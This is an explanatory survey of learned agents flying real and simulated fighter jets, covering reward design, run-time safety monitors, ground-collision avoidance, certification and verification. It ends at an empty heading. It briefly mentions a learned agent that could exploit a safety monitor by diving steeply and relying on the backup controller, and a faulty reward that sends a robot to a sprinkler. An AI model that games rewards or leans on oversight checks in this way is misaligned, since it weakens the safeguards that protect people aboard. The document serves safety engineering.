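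In the check on 100 pairs, a formula ranked the planner's candidate plans and the program measured how often the learned reward agreed. A reward learned from human labels agreed with the formula so poorly that the planner stopped searching and stayed close to the demonstrations, which was safe but gained nothing from the comparisons. When the person who had labelled the training clips replaced the formula, the program relied too heavily on the reward and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. It opened in all 10 when the other researcher did the check. A second pilot could therefore be useful for checking a reward, even one meant to capture only the first pilot's judgement.

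Labelling the planner's own attempts is the most direct form of active query, because it shows the judge what the reward currently encourages. With this labelling and the spread subtracted, the planner opened the drawer in all 10 runs and did as well as it did with 2,000 labels on ordinary recordings. But a formula supplied those labels, and a person might again have been unable to decide the close pairs. The attempts must also differ enough to be worth comparing. A summary of the DAPPER method in IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine attributes the low efficiency of preference queries to policies that produce too little variety.

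Combining comparisons with demonstrations had mixed results. For the simulated runner, gentle search with the crowd's reward scored 480, against 412 for the clone alone. For the drawer task, where the clone was already good, gentle search with the human reward scored lower than the clone, 851 against 898.

Comparisons can also correct a reward function that an engineer has written. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a toy problem in which a robot should visit tomato plants, but a faulty reward function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler. The paper's method reached near-optimal behaviour with relatively few comparisons. A rival method kept sending the robot to the sprinkler, so the judge rarely saw any better behaviour to prefer.

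Engineers can state some flying limits without asking for comparisons, such as a minimum altitude or a maximum g. The Bristol program learned its altitude floor only imperfectly. If engineers wrote that floor in by hand, the pilots' comparisons could be kept for the trade-offs that nobody can state.

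## Learned agents in real fighters and the limits around them, 2020 to 2026

Developers of the learned agents that have flown real fighters mostly trained them by reinforcement learning in simulated fights scored by the simulator. They made little use of recordings of pilots or of pilots' comparisons. Pilots still influenced the results by advising on the rewards, supplying the safety rules, designing the flight tests and sitting in the cockpit ready to take over.

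### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 DARPA began Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to develop combat software that pilots would trust. It opened with a competition in which eight teams wrote agents to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one dogfights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the event from the perspective of its organisers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. In the final, in August 2020, an agent from the small company Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4. It then beat a human F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course, by 5 to 0.

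An aircraft scored by pointing its nose within about one degree of its opponent at a range of 500 to 3,000 feet. According to Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, the damage per second at a distance of d feet was

(3,000 − d)/2,500.

This gives 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 1 at 500 feet. The simulator did not simulate bullets, so the agent did not have to allow for their flight, but it still needed accurate control because one degree at 3,000 feet spans only about 52 feet. An aircraft that sank below an altitude of 1,000 feet lost the fight.

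The agents had much better information than a pilot gets in the air. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's position, speed, attitude, rotation rates and remaining "health" fifty times a second, with no sensor noise. Even NASA's AML program had to estimate where its opponent's nose was pointing. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed similar information, including distance, closing speed and an enlarged outline of the other aircraft, but he had to read it while flying. He also felt none of the acceleration that strains pilots in real flight but also gives them cues.

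Heron's agent won mainly by shooting accurately as the two aircraft flew at each other. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered a competing agent, notes that fighter pilots do not typically use this attack. US training rules generally forbid it because a small mistake can end in a collision. An agent in a simulator can take that risk without endangering anyone. Banger lasted longer in the fifth fight by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the agent's attack, but still lost.

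DeMay and colleagues conclude that the best agents could beat expert pilots, "albeit with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". Five fights against one pilot using unfamiliar equipment are good evidence that an agent could control this simulated F-16 precisely, but weak evidence about air combat. Nobody scored how well either side handled the aircraft.

### Pilots' advice in the reward

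Pope and colleagues describe Lockheed's agent in detail and report that it also beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0. The agent had three neural networks, each of which could fly the whole fight by setting the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. A fourth network chose among them ten times a second.

An untrained agent almost never points its nose within a degree of another aircraft, so it would rarely earn any of the competition's own reward. The team therefore added terms that scored the steps towards a shot. Fighter pilots helped design the reward for the first network, which aimed for the "control zone". This is a cone behind the opponent, roughly 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet, where the opponent cannot remove the pursuer's advantage. The network gained points for sitting behind the opponent and pointing at it, closing from behind and holding a shot. It lost points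 for allowing the opponent a shot, flying low and getting so close that it might overshoot.

The other two networks had no term for being behind the opponent, and that omission alone led them to attack from every side, including head-on. Pilots are taught to get behind the opponent and to avoid head-on attacks.

A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched playbacks of the networks' fights, and the engineers adjusted the rewards until they were satisfied. This was an informal version of preference learning, except that the engineers turned the experts' opinions into formulas by hand. DeMay and colleagues warn that such added reward terms can encourage unintended behaviour and stop an agent from finding better tactics, because the developer has already specified part of the solution.

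Each network first trained against easy scripted opponents. Once it won more than half its fights, the team added harder opponents, including earlier versions of the agent, and gave it more fights against those that often beat it. Training one network took up to a month.

The treatment of the 1,000-foot floor shows how little a reward term can guarantee. At a height of h feet, the penalty was

−4 × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−(h − 1,300)/20))],

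which is almost nothing at 1,400 feet, −2 at 1,300 and nearly −4 at 1,200. An agent that followed it sensibly would turn back well above the floor. Yet the 13 versions that the team tested broke the floor 30 times in 3,900 fights. The version it chose for the final never did so in its 300 test fights. The altitude rule in the Bristol Chase tree had the same weakness.

None of the terms covered smoothness, load factor or the amount of control movement, so a pilot would have had reason to expect the agent to win but not to fly pleasantly.

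The team also found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were around one part in a million, but at 50 decisions a second they sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. To deal with this, the engineers cut the commands to two decimal places and the measurements to six.

Later simulation work has also put off learning from pilots' examples. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained agents to fly simulated F-16s, largely by having them fight copies of themselves, and then connected the agents to a military simulator in which people can fly against them. They plan to make the agents more realistic with imitation learning and explicit feedback from pilots.

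### The X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. In December 2022 four organisations from the ACE programme flew their agents in it at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA had planned to try the agents first on smaller uncrewed aircraft but skipped that stage. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports several flights against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot aboard. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said there were some differences from the simulations but no major problems.

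According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents had learned to fight in simulations that had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. The developers added such rules before the live flights. The agents also had to follow the training rules that pilots follow in practice fights, such as keeping a minimum distance. *Flying* magazine reports that the agent kept to all of them.

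The first dogfights against a crewed F-16 took place in September 2023. In the Air Force's account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the X-62A flew defensive manoeuvres first, then attacks, and finally nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, as it probably was, they were 1.1 seconds from collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the jets flew at Mach 2, which is implausible for a dogfight.

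Hefron declined to say who won the dogfights because the results are classified, so the public evidence from them concerns safety. Kohler writes that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. That is reassuring, but the X-62A can also disengage an agent automatically, and Kohler does not say how often it did so. The claim also covers only the dogfights, not the long series of build-up flights before them, when the team was changing the software.

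### Measuring pilots' trust

DARPA wanted pilots to leave the dogfight to the agent while they managed the wider battle. Pilots gain little from the agent if they keep watching it, but they are in danger if they stop watching an unreliable one. DARPA therefore aimed to match pilots' trust to how well the agent flew, which researchers call calibrating trust.

Test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded physical responses that might show whether they trusted the agent. The Test Pilot School then held a simulator event in January 2023 to assess how well pilots and agents were aligned, and it planned further trust tests in the X-62A. DARPA's account describes these methods but gives no results.

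Physical responses can be misleading signs of whether a pilot trusts the software. Heart rate rises under g regardless of trust, and a calm pilot may just not have noticed a problem. Behaviour is a more direct measure. Researchers can record how often the pilot looks up from the battle-management task, or takes over from an agent that was flying safely, and compare this with the agent's reliability.

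General Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, had warned that pilots would resist uncrewed wingmen unless they were completely satisfied that the machines were safe to fly with. In May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the front seat of the X-62A while AI flew it against a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, Associated Press). The flight showed confidence at the top of the service but did not measure the trust of the pilots who would have to depend on the software.

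### Flights in 2025 and 2026

Most public information about the later flights comes from the companies and government bodies that ran them. They have released counts and descriptions, but few measurements of how the aircraft flew.

Saab and the German company Helsing flew an agent called Centaur in a Gripen E over the Baltic in May and June 2025. Saab (2025) announced in a press release that during three flights the agent carried out complex manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. The third flight, on 3 June, was against a crewed Gripen D and used simulated weapons, according to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. The team varied the speeds, angles and starting positions, and a safety pilot could take control at any time. Helsing describes Centaur's training as reinforcement learning, according to GovCon Exec's *Saab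 Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. Much of the skill at long range is choosing when to approach, fire and turn away, so these flights tested close handling less than a dogfight would.

The Have Remy project brought pilots into the work much earlier. During 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on an agent that could evade a surface-to-air missile. The students defined the scenario and helped shape the training, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), in which the company claims billions of simulated missions within hours. The project was meant to test whether an agent trained in simplified, randomised simulations could fly the real X-62A. Training on many slightly different simulated jets makes an agent less likely to depend on a quirk of one.

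In the air, the pilots received a simulated missile warning and the agent manoeuvred without their help. According to Defense One (2026), a Lockheed executive told reporters that the aircraft had responded in a "tactically appropriate way". Aerospace America quotes a participant who found one flight "extremely nauseating". Such discomfort may be acceptable when a missile is approaching, but it suggests how differently an agent may fly when it is rewarded for survival but not for the comfort of the people aboard.

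In April 2026 the X-62A intercepted a crewed T-38 trainer using its own infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin (2026) counts 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, the AI both locked onto the target and flew the aircraft, whereas human operators had locked onto the target in the earlier dogfights. This removed part of the advantage that the AlphaDogfight agents had gained from perfect information. But Lockheed's release does not give the number of attempts, the accuracy of the final positions or the standard for success. Even 27 successes in 27 independent attempts would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent.

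DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had controlled an F-16 under a programme called VENOM. Unlike the X-62A, which is a one-off research aircraft, the VENOM jets are standard F-16s with an added kit that connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. D'Urso (2026) reports in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that the first modified jet flew about two years after work on the aircraft began. The announcement is evidence that the connection works in an ordinary F-16, but it does not describe the manoeuvres or how well the agent flew them.

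### How run-time assurance works

The developers could let such agents fly because they did not rely on the agents alone for safety. Run-time assurance pairs an untrusted controller with simpler software that can override it.

Suppose an agent has to stay above the ground. Many times a second, a monitor uses the jet's height, speed, bank and dive angle to calculate how low the jet would go if a backup controller took over now. The switching rule passes the agent's commands to the aircraft as long as this lowest point is above the terrain by more than a safety margin. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

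The monitor has to calculate the recovery because height alone is a poor measure of danger. A jet in level flight at 500 metres may be safe, while one diving steeply through 700 metres may already be too low to pull out.

The monitor needs a stricter test for returning control to the agent than for taking it away. The agent's policy has not changed, so if it regains control as soon as the jet is safe, it may dive again, and the jet will alternate between the two controllers. The monitor can wait until the jet is climbing with several seconds of margin, or it can give control to a person instead.

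The X-62A takes the second approach. Its "safety trips" date from the late 1990s, and the Air Force left them unchanged when it installed the learned agents. The Air Current reports that the trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that things still look as though they are going wrong at first, "but then they slowly get better". He credited the trips with keeping every test at the "low risk" level, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

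With this arrangement, engineers can concentrate their checks on the monitor, the switching rule and the backup controller, which are much simpler than a neural network, although this doesn't settle how much they can prove about those parts. The protection also depends on correct sensor readings and on engineers having identified the right limits. Limits can also conflict. For example, a pull-up that avoids the ground may take the jet into the path of another aircraft above it.

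Training also has to account for the monitor. An agent trained in a simulator without one may repeatedly reach the monitor's limits in flight, and each activation will end a test. If the simulator includes the monitor but doesn't penalize the agent for triggering it, the agent may learn to dive too steeply and rely on the backup controller to recover. Developers can discourage this by subtracting points for each activation.

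The Test Pilot School continued work on this part of the system in April 2026 with a programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS, which it ran alongside the intercepts. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes tests of improved safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking operating limits set by its users. The school also installed an outside company's agent, which is a useful trial of whether one set of limits can protect the jet from software developed elsewhere.

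### The last moment to pull up

The monitor's central calculation is how much height a recovery will use. Take a jet diving at an angle γ below the horizon, at a constant speed V, with its wings level. If it pulls at a load factor n, the lift exceeds the part of the weight that acts against it by (n − cos γ) times the weight, so the dive angle shrinks at a rate of

g(n − cos γ)/V.

Meanwhile, the jet loses height at V sin γ. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the height lost for each small change of angle, and adding these up until the jet is level gives

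height lost = (V²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)].

At 250 metres per second, in a 60-degree dive with a pull of 5 g, this is

(250²/9.81) × ln(4.5/4) ≈ 6,370 × 0.118 ≈ 750 metres.

The pull lasts a little over six seconds. The aircraft loses about another 217 metres of height (250 × sin 60°) for each second of delay before it starts.

| Speed (m/s) | Dive angle | Pull | Height lost in the pull (m) | Extra loss per second of delay (m) |
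|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60° | 5 g | 750 | 217 |
| 250 | 60° | 7 g | 510 | 217 |
| 250 | 60° | 3 g | 1,420 | 217 |
| 250 | 30° | 5 g | 210 | 125 |
| 300 | 60° | 5 g | 1,080 | 260 |

Speed matters a great deal because it enters as a square. A fifth more speed adds 44 per cent to the height lost.

A working system has to account for several things the formula leaves out. The jet may need to roll upright first, and building up to 5 g takes time. The jet may also gain speed in the dive or lose it in the pull. At low speed, the wing may stall before it can produce 5 g. A jet that stalls at 70 metres per second in level flight cannot pull 5 g below about 157 metres per second. The monitor must use a pull that the aircraft can achieve in its present state.

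### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The F-16 already carries a system of this kind for its human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it, and the Air Force fielded it in 2014, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance*. Auto GCAS compares the jet's predicted recovery path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot once the jet is clear.

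The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is most valuable when pilots cannot recover the aircraft themselves. In a hard turn, blood drains from the head and the pilot can lose consciousness for many seconds. This happened to a student in Arizona in 2016. His F-16 went into a steep dive while his instructor called on the radio for him to recover, and Auto GCAS pulled it out. By the early 2020s, the system had saved around a dozen pilots, according to official counts.

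The number depends on someone judging that the pilot would otherwise have hit the ground, though there is little doubt in a case like the Arizona one. The record is strong evidence that an automatic override can work in a fighter in daily use. However, it comes from conventional software protecting human pilots, who mostly stay well away from the limit. A learned agent rewarded for winning might fly near the limit far more often.

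Auto GCAS also had to satisfy pilots who fly low on purpose. An unnecessary pull-up can ruin an attack, break up a formation or expose the jet to enemy fire, and a pilot who experiences a few will want to switch the system off. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third.

They expressed the second requirement as the time left in a dive before a pull-up would no longer work. Research during the system's development suggested that pilots who know where the ground is normally start their own recovery with more than about 1.5 seconds left. If the system waits until less than that remains, it will seldom interrupt a pilot who is in control.

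In the 60-degree dive, the jet loses about 325 metres of height in 1.5 seconds. The system has to act within that band, because acting higher would be a nuisance and acting lower would be too late to prevent a crash. The band also has to allow for errors in the map, the jet's estimated position and its predicted recovery, so with better data the system can wait longer without being less safe.

### Why a safety pilot may react too slowly

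Suppose the automatic system takes half a second to begin its pull and a safety pilot takes two seconds to notice a problem, decide what to do and pull back on the stick. In the same dive, the system can start reacting as late as four seconds before impact, when the jet is about 860 metres above the ground, but the pilot has to recognise the danger five and a half seconds before, at about 1,180 metres.

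At that height, two seconds remain before the last possible pull-up. By the 1.5-second standard, a competent pilot could still be diving deliberately. A safety pilot who waits until the dive is clearly abnormal will therefore take over too late. To take over in time, the safety pilot will sometimes have to interrupt an agent that was about to recover by itself.

An instructor judging a human student can draw on years of seeing how students go wrong. Problems are harder to spot early in an agent that learned by fighting copies of itself, because how normal a manoeuvre looks may be a poor guide to whether it will work. The person judging the agent may also be under heavy g or feeling sick. A startled pilot who takes control and makes large, rapid corrections can set off a pilot-induced oscillation.

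A pilot can also take over too soon after the automatic system has acted. Gray describes the first moments of a safety trip as alarming, so a pilot who seizes the controls at once could disrupt a recovery that is working. The X-62A reduces this risk by stabilising the jet before handing over control.

Test planners can also give the pilot more time to react by adding height. If a practice dogfight has an artificial floor 3,000 metres above the real ground, and a jet breaks through it in the 60-degree dive, the pilot still has about ten seconds to start pulling up. Extra height does not help in a head-on pass with 1.1 seconds between the jets, and it is not available to a jet that must fly low to avoid a missile.

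## What can be verified before a learned controller flies

Run-time monitors and safety pilots have made test flights of learned agents acceptable, but an air force needs evidence before take-off if it wants to use a learned controller in everyday service. For ordinary flight software, that evidence begins with a written requirement. Nobody could write one for handling skill, which is why engineers turned to learning.

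### Tracing software to requirements

The usual standard for flight software is DO-178C, issued in 2011 by the US standards body RTCA and published in Europe as ED-12C. The amount of checking it requires depends on the worst effect a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Every condition, shown to change its decision by itself |
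| B | Hazardous | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | No coverage of the code required |

Engineers work down from a system requirement to detailed software requirements and then to code, recording the links in both directions. For an automatic pull-up, the requirement might be to start a recovery when the predicted clearance above the terrain falls below a margin, unless the jet is landing. The code would contain a line such as

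if clearance < margin and not landing, then recover.

The testers write their tests from the requirement. At Level A, three tests are enough for this line. Low clearance in normal flight must trigger a recovery, while ample clearance in normal flight and low clearance during a landing must not. Together they show that each condition can change the outcome while the other stays the same. The standard then requires the testers to check which parts of the program have run, in order to catch behaviour that no requirement calls for. If a line never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

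The check hardly works on a neural network, whose program is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can exercise the whole program. The network's behaviour comes from thousands of weights, and no requirement explains why one of them is 0.37 rather than 0.41. Engineers can still use DO-178C to show that the jet's computer does the arithmetic correctly, but a badly trained network would also pass. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, calls the requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying systems developed from data.

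Tacit skill makes the problem worse because engineers have no reference against which to check a well-flown turn. The weights of a network that finds runways in camera images are just as hard to trace, but the runway has a known position, so engineers can require the network to locate it within a set distance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe another network, a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The US regulator, the FAA, has agreed how Collins can show compliance with the rules. The network does the job of a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can compare the two outputs.

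### Limits that can be written down

Requirements are missing for only part of the pilot's job. "Stay at least 1,000 feet above the ground", "do not exceed 7 g" and "stay at least 500 feet from the other aircraft" are ordinary requirements. Engineers can test and monitor compliance with them whether a network or a hand-written program is flying.

Such limits still need careful wording. An altitude limit has to specify how the jet measures its height, how much error is allowed and whether a dip lasting a tenth of a second counts. Checking commands one at a time isn't enough, because forward stick that is harmless for one second at 1,500 metres may be dangerous if held for ten. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) proposes that developers show that both single actions and sequences of actions keep the aircraft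 out of dangerous states.

Whether the turn was flown well is a matter of judgement. An engineer could require that the load change by no more than 2 g per second, but a pilot might still dislike a turn that met this limit. In the drone experiments, the annotator wrote a sensible formula for scoring loops but then disagreed with it on about two-fifths of the untied pairs.

Developers can measure a controller's handling quality by asking instructors to judge a sample of its flights. If instructors accept 95 of 100 flights that were not used in training, the true acceptance rate is probably between 89 and 98 per cent. That rate would be far too low for safety, but it might be good enough for a simulated opponent, where a clumsy turn only disrupts a lesson. The sample should include some flights twice, because an instructor who judges the same turn differently on different days is a poor standard.

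Splitting the problem this way lets developers demand much stronger evidence for the limits than for the style of flying. The two aren't completely separate, because a smooth, late pull-up may please the judges but use up most of the margin above the ground.

### What a readable reward leaves unchecked

Bewley and colleagues want models of expert knowledge to be readable partly so that people can verify them. A small reward tree largely meets this aim when it is used to score trainees. The tree alone determines the score, so an instructor can compare every leaf with the syllabus and check whether any flight below the altitude floor can score well.

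When a tree is used to fly a jet, most of the system lies outside the tree. In the Bristol experiments, the tree only scored neural networks' predictions of up to 2,000 steps, and each decision also depended on the planner's random command sequences.

Even if the tree had a perfect altitude rule with an enormous penalty below 50 units, it would score a dive as safe if the networks predicted an altitude of 52 where the real jet would reach 48. The planner could also miss a recovery because none of its random sequences contained one. Checking all 17 leaves of the Chase tree, with which the jet went below its floor in 1.6 per cent of flights, would not show how often either failure occurs.

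Making the policy readable helps verification more than making the reward readable. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama trained small decision trees to imitate neural networks that had learned to play games. They proved that a tree always returned the ball in a toy version of Pong, after an earlier check had found a case in which it missed. The proof was possible because simple equations described the ball and paddle exactly. A tree that flies a jet would be just as easy to read, but a proof about it would also need equations for the jet.

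### Proving a property for every input

A formal proof can cover infinitely many situations, which no set of tests can do. Most proof work on neural networks relies on a simple building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise.

Consider an invented network with two such units that chooses how hard to pull, in g, from the height h in hundreds of metres:

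pull = 1 + 2 × max(0, 5 − h) − max(0, 3 − h).

Two short calculations prove that the pull is at least 3 g at every height from 0 to 400 metres, because only two combinations of on and off units can occur in this range. Between 300 and 400 metres, the first unit is on and the second is off, so the pull is 11 − 2h, where h is the height in hundreds of metres. This is lowest at 400 metres, where it equals 3 g. Below 300 metres, both units are on and the pull is 8 − h, which is always at least 5 g.

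With 300 units, each either on or off, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that avoids checking most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear inequalities. Reluplex first allows solutions that violate the units' on-or-off rule, then repairs the violations, and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when repairs keep failing.

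They applied it to an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers had calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers. The designers then trained 45 small networks, with 300 units each, to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. Each network receives the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading and both speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

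Katz and colleagues checked 42 networks for one property and proved that none would ever advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead and approaching nearly head-on at high speed. For another property, Reluplex found an input for which a network gave advice it should not have given, and some queries ran out of time.

These proofs cover a single piece of advice at one instant. They do not show that two aircraft will miss each other if they follow the advice for a minute. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran tested whether the same early networks would prevent collisions over time. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice and an intruder that flew straight, and still found starting positions that led to collisions.

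The tools have improved a great deal since 2017. Newer programs calculate upper and lower bounds on each unit's output and divide the problem only where the bounds are too loose. The best tools in the annual competition now answer most of the ACAS Xu questions in seconds. The 2022 competition included an image network with about 138 million weights, but size alone is a misleading measure because the questions about that network concerned small changes to particular images. Proving something about a wide range of inputs, such as every speed and attitude at which a fighter might enter a turn, is much harder.

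Another weakness is that many tools assume exact arithmetic, while an aircraft's computer rounds after every calculation. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that a network can fail on inputs that such a tool has certified as safe. Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent had a related problem when rounding differences between graphics processors turned wins into losses.

### The F-16 benchmark

In 2018, Peter Heidlauf, Alexander Collins, Michael Bolender and Stanley Bak published a test problem for verifying a fighter's whole control loop. According to Search, who used the same aircraft model, 13 equations describe the F-16's forces, rotation, attitude, position and engine lag. The controller adds three variables. Its inner part steadies the jet and follows demands for load factor and roll rate. Its outer part flies automatic manoeuvres, including one that rolls the wings level and pulls up to avoid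 the ground.

The original benchmark is hard to verify even though it contains no neural network. Simulating the jet from one starting state is quick, but a proof has to cover every starting state in a range. The equations are also nonlinear and change abruptly when the controller switches from rolling to pulling.

The usual approach is reachability analysis. The program starts with a box that contains all the permitted starting states. It calculates a new box that is certain to contain the jet's state a fraction of a second later, and repeats this to the end of the manoeuvre. If no box touches the ground, the jet will not hit the ground from any permitted starting state.

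Each new box has to be made slightly too large to ensure it contains every possible state, and the excess accumulates. If the box grows by 2 per cent every 0.1 seconds, it will be 1.02¹⁵⁰, or about 19.5, times as wide after 15 seconds. An initial uncertainty of 10 metres in height becomes 195 metres, and the box may reach the ground even though no real flight would. Smaller starting boxes reduce the error, but splitting the range of each of the 16 variables in half produces 65,536 boxes.

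Heidlauf and colleagues published simulations and a set of challenges, but they did not prove that the jet avoids the ground from every state in a range. In a later version for competitions, the jet must stay above zero altitude for 15 seconds, starting from a narrow range of steep, banked, nose-down attitudes. The tools in that contest search for a crash, which can show that the controller is unsafe in the model but not that it is safe.

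Similar competitions for systems with neural controllers have used a simplified aeroplane model with 12 variables and a horizon of only two seconds, whereas a hard 180-degree turn takes about 11 seconds. The tools can therefore check precise properties of a network, or of a controlled system over a short time, but proving that a learned controller stays within its limits throughout a fast-jet manoeuvre is much harder. Proofs are more practical for the simpler backup controller and switching rule used in run-time assurance.

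### How many flights would be enough

Testing requires only a way to recognise a failure, not equations. If a controller's true chance of failure is p per flight, its chance of completing 100 test flights without a failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.0295. At 95 per cent confidence, therefore, 100 flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent.

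For larger numbers of clean flights, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by that number. Lockheed's AlphaDogfight agent had 300 clean test fights, so its failure rate could still have been as high as 1 per cent. The true limit may be higher, because the team had 13 versions to choose from and the one with the cleanest record could have been partly lucky.

If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5 per cent gives

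T ≈ 3/λ.

For airliners, regulators usually take "extremely improbable" to mean less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night. A fleet of 1,000 jets, each flying 300 hours a year, would need 10,000 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

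Fighters crash more often than airliners, so an air force might accept a higher loss rate than an airline would. To show a rate below one loss in 100,000 hours, the same fleet would need to fly 300,000 hours without a loss, which would take one year. That is feasible for a system already in service but not for a prototype. To show that an event happens less than once in 1,000 flights, about 3,000 flights without the event are enough.

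In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing could not realistically measure software failure rates so low that confirming them would take three billion flight hours. For conventional software, the industry relies instead on disciplined development and independent backups. Requirements provide less support for the safety of a learned controller, so more of the evidence has to come from testing, which is weakest for rare disasters.

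The arithmetic also assumes that the controller stays the same and that the tests resemble real use. Ribeiro and colleagues note that retraining can change how a network relates its inputs to its actions, even if the developer wanted only a small improvement. They consider the retrained network a new model that needs certifying again if it does a safety-critical job. Clean flights from before the retraining don't count toward the new model's record.

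A thousand computers, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, could simulate three billion hours of flight in about four months. Engineers can save more time by concentrating on dangerous conditions. If a severe gust occurs in one flight in 10,000, and the controller fails in one of every 100 such flights and never otherwise, the overall failure rate is one in a million flights, but a few thousand simulated gusts are enough to estimate it. The estimate depends on how accurate the assumed frequency of gusts is, and it leaves out any danger the engineers did not think to simulate.

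### When the simulator is wrong

A simulation measures only the simulated jet's failure rate, however many hours it runs. Ribeiro and colleagues would therefore require developers to show that the simulated aircraft and its surroundings respond to actions as the real ones do.

Small differences between the simulator and the real aircraft can matter near a limit. A jet at 250 metres per second in a 60-degree dive loses about 750 metres of height if it pulls out at 5 g. If the real aircraft manages only 4.5 g because it is carrying heavier stores, it loses about 850 metres. An extra delay of 0.2 seconds in the controls adds another 43 metres. A controller that always cleared the ground by 100 metres in the simulator would therefore crash in the real jet.

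Flight models are usually least reliable where a fighter pilot's skill matters most. The textbook model behind the F-16 benchmark comes from wind-tunnel tests of a scale model and is meant for speeds up to about Mach 0.6. The level turn at 200 metres per second is close to that limit at sea level. Airflow is also harder to predict near a stall than in gentle flight. A policy trained by trial and error may find a manoeuvre that works only because of an error in the simulator.

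Sensors add another gap. Search points out that the X-62A's agents received the opponent's state directly, in fewer than 100 numbers. An operational aircraft would have to extract this from megabits of sensor data per second. Warning receivers report threats that are not there, infrared cameras can lose a target against the sky, and without satellite navigation the jet's position estimate can drift by 0.8 nautical miles or more an hour. The infrared intercepts of 2026 began to close this gap for one sensor.

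Engineers narrow the differences in stages. According to Search, teams for the X-62A first ran their agents with simulated aircraft software, then with real flight hardware on the ground, and finally in the air. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers usually train a network on powerful computers, but it runs on a much smaller one aboard the aircraft. Developers must show that the network behaves the same way on both.

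Engineers can also use flight data to correct the simulator, but even a hundred ordinary flights provide little data about a stall in a hard turn. The test team has to approach such conditions deliberately, in small steps, and compare each result with the simulator's prediction before going further.

### Civil rules in 2026

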